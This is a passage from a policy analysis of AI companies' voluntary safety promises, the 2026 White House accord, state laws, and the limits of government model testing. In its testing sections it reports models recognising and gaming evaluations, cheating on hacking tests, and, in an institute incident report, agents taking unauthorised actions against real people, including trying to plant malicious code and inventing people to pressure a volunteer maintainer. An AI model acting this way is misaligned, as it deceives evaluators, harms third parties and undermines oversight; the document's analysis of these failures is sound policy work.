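The Seoul promise was easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by March 2025, a month after the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. Counting frameworks doesn't measure their quality. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade the leading developers in July and December 2025, and the best overall grade both times was a C+.

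Companies also released models without the documents they had led people to expect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, but Google said it had kept its commitments. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI missed its own 10 May deadline for a finished framework and published one in August.

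Other companies changed their pledges. In February 2025, Google dropped an older pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That April, OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

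Complacency does not seem to explain the OpenAI and Anthropic changes. Both companies cited competitors, and Anthropic's chief science officer argued it made little sense to bind one company while others continued. Their reasoning resembles the behavior of players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, who knew the danger but still took risks when their rivals did. Complacency is more likely among people who heard the original promise. A voter or legislator who took comfort from Anthropic's pledge in 2023 may well not know that the company later withdrew it.

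### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, so the title does not refer to machines far more capable than people. The White House also called the text a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lists the four layers that each company agreed to put in place:

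1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They were already doing some of this or had promised it before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

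A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump described it as "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies also don't have to publish their audit results. The signatories' only statement about future law was that "it may make sense to codify these steps" at some later point.

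Two readings of the accord appeared within hours, and that sentence allows both. Basu reported that David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility", treated the accord as mission accomplished. Dario Amodei, the industry's leading advocate of a slowdown, called it "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called it a start.

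The accord provides only for meetings between companies and sets no date for considering a law, whereas the ozone convention set up regular meetings between governments. Trump had said earlier that day that he would never "stifle" the technology, so companies had little reason to fear that he would regulate them if the accord failed.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but notes that it leaves questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Self-regulation has advantages because a company's engineers understand its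 models better than officials do and can change a test in a week, while a legislature may need a year to amend a law.

The case against relying on self-regulation is more about companies' motives than their knowledge. In September, before the accord, the Brookings Institution published Tom Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which asks how to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler had chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications. A company's engineers may know exactly how dangerous a model is, but its directors still have to choose between fixing it and releasing it before a rival does. An external auditor could help if it had the power to delay a release, but under the accord it only reports to the company that hired it.

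### Senator Cruz's objection to the Warner bill

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a binding measure. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. It would have required frontier developers to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill.

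A binding bill failed on the day that companies signed a voluntary accord, which looks like crowding out, but the accord is not among the reasons Cruz gave for objecting to the bill, as reported in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal standard must deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, warned against legislating in haste, and described AI as a race with China. He said he was still working with two other senators on his own bill on catastrophic risk.

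The timing also suggests that the accord was not the cause. Cruz objected before the White House released the text. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. Almost three weeks earlier, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a split over how far the law should go. Cruz could have known that the accord was coming, but the disagreement was already weeks old and can be explained without it.

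Cruz blocked another AI bill the next day. The bill, from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The accord's four layers do not cover such lawsuits, so the accord can hardly have been his reason for blocking the bill.

Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill had little chance of becoming law even without the accord, because Warner would still have needed the agreement of all 100 senators, then the House, and then the signature of a president who opposed regulation. He promised to keep trying after the election.

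### The accord by December

Trump suggested at the signing that a committee of about ten people would watch over the accord, and said he would soon name someone to oversee it. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. This may be the oversight he meant, but appointing senior officials to a group does not by itself give anyone the power to inspect or fine a company.

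In November, auditors were still asking for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the accord. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar argument and wants rules that stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would gain from a requirement to hire accredited auditors, but the problem they describe is real. If each company can choose its auditor and nobody sets a standard, an auditor who finds few faults will cost less to deal with and may win more work. Accountancy had the same problem, and after the Enron fraud, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

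O'Brien and Miller found the same gap in the 2023 commitments. By 2026, companies had promised more detailed oversight, but the public still could not be sure who would carry it out or how well.

Congress had not written the accord into law by early December, and the accord had not persuaded all legislators to stop seeking stronger legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

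### What the accord would change in a race

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the accord in November 2026. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, making their AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate AI engineering to the first that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a large commercial prize.

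A company in the model slows down only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan calls the required reduction per month the hurdle:

hurdle in a race = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies (3), and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits (0.25%). The rate is multiplied by N because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. κ is how much a month's lead improves a company's odds (0.075), and π is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the prize (0.5). The hurdle is therefore 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule made all three companies move at the same speed, none could gain a lead and each would count the full danger, so the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25%. Companies in a race therefore require about 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay.

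The accord changes none of the numbers in this formula, so in the model it does not slow the race. Gan also calculated what other measures would do:

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One company nearly stops its capability research | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| All race but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
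| A common rule sets one speed for all | 0.06% | 6% |

In the third case, the accord's audits have persuaded every company to do five times as much safety work. The danger falls by about 21 percentage points, but the companies also speed up because each month of haste is now less dangerous. This risk compensation offsets only part of the gain. Gan measured it more directly by making safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%, but they race faster, so it falls only to 66%. Across a range of such improvements, the extra speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

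The percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the model would produce a race at the assumed speed. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule still reduces the risk, to about 4%, but the benefit is smaller. The model treats safety effort as fixed and cannot show how well the accord's audits would work.

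Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint than Fudenberg and Koh, who found that companies can keep to a slow pace if the danger is high enough. They differ partly because Gan's model has each company choose one level of effort for the whole period, so none can punish a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can react to each other, and the threat of a renewed race helps deter them from speeding up. Real companies can also react, if they notice what their rivals are doing.

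In Gan's model, the accord could still produce false confidence even if every company obeyed it, because the signatories did not promise to slow down. A legislator who was worried about the race and felt reassured by the accord would relax about a danger it does not address. Writing its four layers into law would not fix this, because a company could meet every requirement and race as fast as before.

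### Public opinion after the promises

Polls from 2023 show no sign that voluntary promises reduced public concern about AI. In December 2022, 38% of Americans surveyed by the Pew Research Center said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. The share was 52% in a survey that began ten days after the first White House commitments in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

Concern rose mainly because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and it might have risen more without the promises. Concern is also different from support for regulation. Pew found in August 2024 that 58% of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In 2025, 80% told Gallup that they would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

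Concern about AI did fall in one series of surveys, by Gallup and Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. Reassurance from companies may have contributed, but so may familiarity, since many more people had by then used a chatbot without being harmed.

These polls can rule out a collapse in public demand for regulation, but not a small decline. A lasting fall of 10 points, the size found in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, would probably show up in polls that repeated the same question about regulation. The fall of less than 2 points that Kim and colleagues found would be within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for a survey of 1,000 people. None of these polls covers the weeks around the 2026 accord, and Roll Call described the public as growing more sceptical of AI in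 the month of the accord.

The accord also does not seem to have quietened campaigners, who reacted most strongly in those experiments. In the same October newsletter that reported the accord, Hiscott and Hendrycks, who write for the Center for AI Safety, reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. In November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups went to court to block further development of the most advanced models.

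### Legislators who cited promises

Of all legislators, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came closest to using the accord as a reason to wait. After the White House meeting, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he committed to no bill. When reporters asked about legislation, he praised the industry's statement of principles, with its "robust internal controls" and layers of review. He did not say that the accord made a law unnecessary.

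Johnson also had other reasons to wait. According to Duball, he said that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus had been "elusive". Two weeks before the accord, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Johnson would probably have waited even without the accord, but it may have made waiting easier to defend, because he could point to something the companies had agreed to do.

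Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, saw the accord as a step toward rules. He suggested that the government find out which "self-imposed regs" companies could work within, then perhaps build a certification scheme. He thought the work could also guide state legislatures. His view resembles Abbott and Snidal's argument that weak agreements let governments learn what stronger ones should contain.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, used voluntary regulation as an argument for legislation. He asked the Senate whether it trusted companies on the way to "the biggest IPOs in human history" to restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. A company's promise can increase demand for legislation by drawing attention to the lack of enforcement, though probably mainly among people who already distrusted the company.

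In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue them if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main complaint was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he feared would give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that companies' voluntary promises were not enforceable. Each side was therefore arguing that the other's approach risked complacency.

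Industry has asked more openly than legislators have for promises to count in place of law. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This could spare companies duplicate paperwork, but it could also let them replace a binding state measure with a weaker one.

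### Incidents, lobbying and China

In 2026, the same events pushed companies toward making promises and legislators toward passing laws. OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed thousands of security incidents. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

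These incidents created an opening for legislation. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. On the day of the accord, Hawley called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Senator Andy Kim cited the recent incidents in support of Warner's bill, and Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if an AI catastrophe happened before the election.

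The incidents make it hard to measure the accord's effect on support for legislation. Companies signed it when alarm was high, and the alarm may have offset any loss of support the accord caused. Comparing the politics of AI before and after 29 September would not separate the two effects. If the incidents stop, alarm may fade, and the accord will be easier to present as sufficient.

Lobbying could also explain why Congress did not act. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees backed by more than $100 million, to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law. One of its main donors is Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI. But Anthropic, another signatory, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group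 that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

Not all the executives opposed a law, so the accord was not simply an industry-wide plan to prevent one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry warnings that met "political intransigence in Washington" two weeks before the accord. For some signatories, the accord may have been the most that this president would accept. Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026) reported that industry leaders were also preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, which gave them a reason to look responsible to both parties.

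Trump also said on the day of the accord that the race with China had no second place. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he refused calls for closer cooperation, although the two governments had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Cruz cited the same rivalry in opposing Warner's bill. A politician who believes that regulation would hand China the lead has a reason to oppose it whether or not companies have promised anything. This belief concerns the drawbacks of regulation, so it is not complacency. It may be wrong, but being more candid about how weak voluntary promises are would not change it.

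### From promises to statutes

The promises of 2023 soon led to binding requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 "built on the voluntary commitments", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Among other things, the order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither president needed a vote in Congress, so both could act quickly.

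State law has lasted longer. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers already published such frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would make existing practices compulsory.

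This is the best example of an AI promise becoming law. The Seoul commitments had already made safety frameworks common, so the law required few changes from companies, and gaps in compliance with the commitments gave legislators a reason to act. The state can now fine a company up to $1 million for each violation.

But SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. Each company chooses its own limits and faces penalties if it fails to disclose or follow them. New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter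 deadline than California's.

Both states adopted roughly what companies had already promised and dropped something stricter. That fits the suspicion that a voluntary standard makes it easier to pass a matching law and harder to pass a stricter one. The pattern doesn't prove this, because both stricter bills also faced heavy lobbying, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Two months after the law was signed, the six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. Those subject to the law were promising something they would soon have had to do anyway.

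The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to write a safety framework with defined levels of risk, much as companies had promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must do the same for the duties that chapter doesn't cover. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

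## Safety institutes and model testing as sources of reassurance

The state and European laws leave most safety testing to the companies that build the models. Government safety institutes also test some models. Voters and legislators may trust the institutes' scientists more than a company's promise, because the scientists have no product to sell.

People may trust safety institutes and model tests too much. This gives them false assurance, which is more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. The existence of an institute can falsely assure people if they assume it has the power to stop a dangerous model, and a passed test can do the same if they assume that a model that passes is safe.

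### The British and American institutes

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023) was the founding document of Britain's institute, AISI. It called a better understanding of AI's risks the "first step" and said this understanding would then inform regulation. AISI tests models before and after release and shares what it learns with other governments. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that AISI is "not a regulator" and that companies remain responsible for their own release decisions.

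The American government announced its own institute the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models.

Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI early access, but six months later three of the four had reportedly not provided it for their latest models, according to *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British organisation that researches AI and data policy. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a committee of MPs had asked the next government to identify the developers that had refused.

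Access then improved. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and by 2026 companies were letting AISI switch off some of their safeguards during tests. But access still depended on the goodwill of the companies and the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A British voter who believed that government scientists were checking the newest models could have been wrong for those 17 days without knowing it.

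Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute's chair said that security had been the focus from the start, but the Ada Lovelace Institute saw a turn away from safety towards national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as an end to using security as an excuse for regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber and biological dangers under voluntary agreements, but Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome foreign regulation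 of American ones.

According to the British announcement, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a "revitalised" institute would also "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake". That aim can conflict with looking for dangers, because the institute will sometimes find reasons for people to be less confident. A minister who wants faster adoption may prefer to hear about the tests that found no dangers.

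Ministers have cited the institute when MPs asked about safety. In May 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure that companies developed AI responsibly. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named the institute first, then a private testing industry and regulation of AI where people use it, according to Westminster Brief. By November, three years after the "first step", Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as MPs noted in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

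This does not show that the institute took the place of a law. The government also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and believed existing regulators should handle most uses of AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether the institute made MPs less interested in legislation.

### What testers can measure

AISI has been open about the limits of its tests. In 2024 it wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". That October, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

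Testers can't be sure they have seen everything a model can do. A model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt, extra training or access to other software. Testers also have little time before a release. In 2024, AISI's quick automated tests took a few days but were not very accurate. Its most thorough tests, in which experts attacked the model, could take several weeks, and the experts usually tried each scenario only once.

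The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined these problems more widely. Between January and April 2024, its researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society groups, and reviewed the published research. Thirteen of the 16 said that tests can show a model is unsafe but can't prove it is safe. The researchers chose this small group, so the interviews show what informed people thought and do not measure how often tests fail.

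Interviewees said that outside testers often got access through their relationship with a company, which could compromise their independence. Testers usually sent questions to a finished model and could not inspect its training data. Most tests covered only text in English, and few measured what happens when people use a model at work or at home. Developers could game a test by training a model on the questions or choosing tests it would pass. A company might also change a model after the test and release a version that nobody outside had examined.

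Since 2024, AISI has started running long tests in which models carry out tasks as agents in simulated computer networks. These resemble real use more closely than a list of questions does. But gaming has become harder to control, because models now game tests without any help from their developers. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. It also found that the usual limits on computing power affect how capable a model appears, so a test with a tight limit can underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

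### How much a pass should lower the estimate of danger

Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. The test catches 120 of them and passes the other 80 along with all 800 safe models, so the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is:

80 / (80 + 800) ≈ 9%

A pass more than halves the chance that a model is dangerous, so the test is well worth running. But one in every 11 models that pass is still dangerous, and people who take "passed" to mean "safe" overlook this. If a pass leads people to use a model more than 2.2 times as much as they would have used an untested one, expected harm rises, assuming that harm grows in proportion to use.

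The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on a failure. If the company releases the 120 models that failed, 20% of the models in use are dangerous, the same share as without testing. So a government that says it tests new models has told the public little until it also says what happens to the ones that fail.

A pass means less when the test catches fewer dangerous models:

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
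|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 0% | 20% |

A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. If half the dangerous models that the test would have caught do this, the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises from 9% to 15%. Models that can recognise tests are also likely to be more capable, and so perhaps more often dangerous. If 40% of them were dangerous, a model that passed the weakened test would still have a 32% chance of being dangerous, higher than the 20% for an untested model of the earlier kind.

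Extra tests may not help. A second test that also catches 60% would lower the danger from 9% to about 4% if it missed different models from the first, but would barely lower it if the same models recognised both tests.

There is evidence that models can recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts from tests and real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are probably better at it.

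Testers can also miss behaviour simply because it is rare. In AISI tests in July 2026, one OpenAI model took forbidden actions in one of its 35 runs. If that was its true rate and the runs were independent, testers who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of seeing no forbidden actions.

Careful wording can convey these limits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It reported "no confirmed instances" of sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help. Summarizing this as "AI models do not sabotage research" omits that the finding covers only confirmed instances, four models and one setting.

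### The Nimrod Review

Aviation has a much older testing tradition than AI, but it has also produced false assurance. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had escaped during or after the refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The pipe and the refuelling equipment had been in the fleet for decades.

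The Nimrod already had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn it up between 2001 and 2005. Its purpose was to find hazards like the one that destroyed the aircraft, but it missed that hazard.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left unresolved more than 40% of the hazards it had listed, yet gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. QinetiQ, which was supposed to check the work independently, approved it without reading the reports.

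Thirty good years were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a fault destroys one aircraft every 30 years on average, there is about a 37% chance of no loss in the first 30 years. There had also been a recent warning in 2004, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, which landed safely. As in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses, the lucky outcome did not alarm people enough.

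A review that would approve an aircraft whether or not it was safe is like the test in the last row of the table, which catches nothing. Its approval should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. But the Nimrod's safety case looked like the product of years of expert work, so it probably made people more confident than they would have been with no review. Japanese officials made a similar assumption about nuclear power before the Fukushima accident.

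Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to encourage their writers to look for dangers instead of arguing that none remained. Several AI companies now write safety cases or similar documents about their own models. These companies have a commercial reason to reach a favourable conclusion, and they have no decades-long record of safe operation to support it.

### Old words with weaker meanings

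Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have also changed what these words mean, and that this lowers the standard AI has to meet, especially when armed forces buy it.

Khlaaf and Myers West explain that in older fields such as nuclear power, public institutions first decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers then use a safety case to show that a system stays within that limit where people will use it. They criticise Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework for using safety cases to set targets, which lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Other developers promise to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no probability and do not define the term. Officials who recognise the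 vocabulary may assume that a system has met the older standard and approve it when it has only "a veneer of safety".

Engineers grade industrial safety functions, such as an emergency shut-off, by how often they fail when needed. The least demanding of the four grades allows failure up to 10% of the time, and the most demanding up to 0.01%. The imaginary test above misses 40% of dangerous models, so it would not qualify for even the lowest grade. Nobody can yet measure the miss rate of real AI tests well enough to grade them.

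The argument is convincing about vocabulary, but the Nimrod's safety case used the term in its traditional sense and still failed. Insisting on the older definitions would help only if somebody also checked the work. The criticism also applies less to AISI, which defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, close to the traditional meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West also treated fears about autonomous AI as speculative, a view that events in 2026 have made much harder to defend.

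### When an institute raises the alarm

The best reply to the worry that testing institutes' reassurance breeds complacency is that they often publish bad news. Early in 2024 AISI reported that people could immediately get around chatbots' safeguards with basic techniques, and its warnings in 2026 were far more serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in late July in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

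AISI warned against reading too much into this. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, the developers' filters were off, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI also could not tell how far the agents believed the exercise was fictional. If they did, the test may have overstated how badly they would behave in real use. Models that recognise a test can therefore seem worse than they are, as well as better. In October, however, AISI reported that Mythos 5 attacked no less often in a replay when told that its target was real.

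The incident also showed that the testers had been complacent. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models, which were trained to behave well. They had accepted the risk of open internet access for the same reason, and AISI admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Like the Nimrod's engineers, they had relied on a good record, but AISI found its mistake before anyone was hurt and made it public. In September, AISI announced that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

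The government responded within weeks. On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about AISI's incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. He listed £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and said that AISI was tightening its own security. He also offered reassurance, saying that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Yet he said that every affected organisation had met the applicable cybersecurity standards, so meeting those standards was evidently not enough to prevent the incidents.

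The government went further in October, when the Cabinet Office promised in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to look at how organisations could report near misses, and at whether a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament should cover AI systems that escape human control. On 19 October ministers proposed an amendment to that bill. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that it would let the government inspect AI companies whose products are relied on by critical services such as energy suppliers, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the details would follow consultation with industry.

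AISI deserves only part of the credit, because the £115 million belonged to a wider defence plan and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would have alarmed ministers anyway. But AISI disclosed an embarrassing failure in its own laboratory, which a testing body that only reassured people would have kept quiet about. Its findings helped to move a government that had long relied on voluntary cooperation towards a binding measure.

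### What makes an institute informative

An institute is more likely to inform people if it has to publish its results. AISI publishes only a selection and withholds commercially sensitive or secret details. When it says nothing about a model, the model may have passed, failed or never been tested, so readers have no reason to change their estimate of the danger. AISI has a good reason to keep its test questions confidential, since developers could train models on them. It could still publish which models it tested, which companies refused testing and how serious any problems it found were.

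Legal powers determine what happens after a failure. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety, including the lack of a legal right to access models and of a power to halt their release. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in 2024 that testing means little without the power to halt a release, and compared the existing system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own trials. Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models, and cites research finding that 7% of releases reached Britain later than the United States or not at all. More powers could increase such delays.

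A power to block releases could also create false assurance. People would probably take permission to release a model as proof of its safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute judged current tests less ready for licensing than for any other use. Since tests can reveal danger but can't prove safety, a law could let a regulator block models that fail without certifying those that pass.

Stating a test's limits helps only if the people who rely on the result see them. AISI has put its warnings in long technical documents, while ministers have told the public that the institute will raise confidence in AI. Announcements would be more useful if they gave the limits in the same sentence as the result. One could say, for example, that testers saw no sabotage in a given number of runs, in one setting, with a version of the model that the company may since have changed.

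An institute that reassures people, by contrast, tests by invitation and chooses which results to publish, and its government presents its existence as proof that someone is in control. The external audits in the September accord are open to the same criticism, because companies need not publish the results. An institute that depends on invitations may also be less willing to publish a harsh report on one model, since it could lose access to the next. AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI in its July report despite that risk, which a legal right of access would remove.

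## How an optimistic verdict can defeat itself

Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without changing its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton contrasted the comet with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but its depositors hear a rumour that it can't pay them. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails, because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true.

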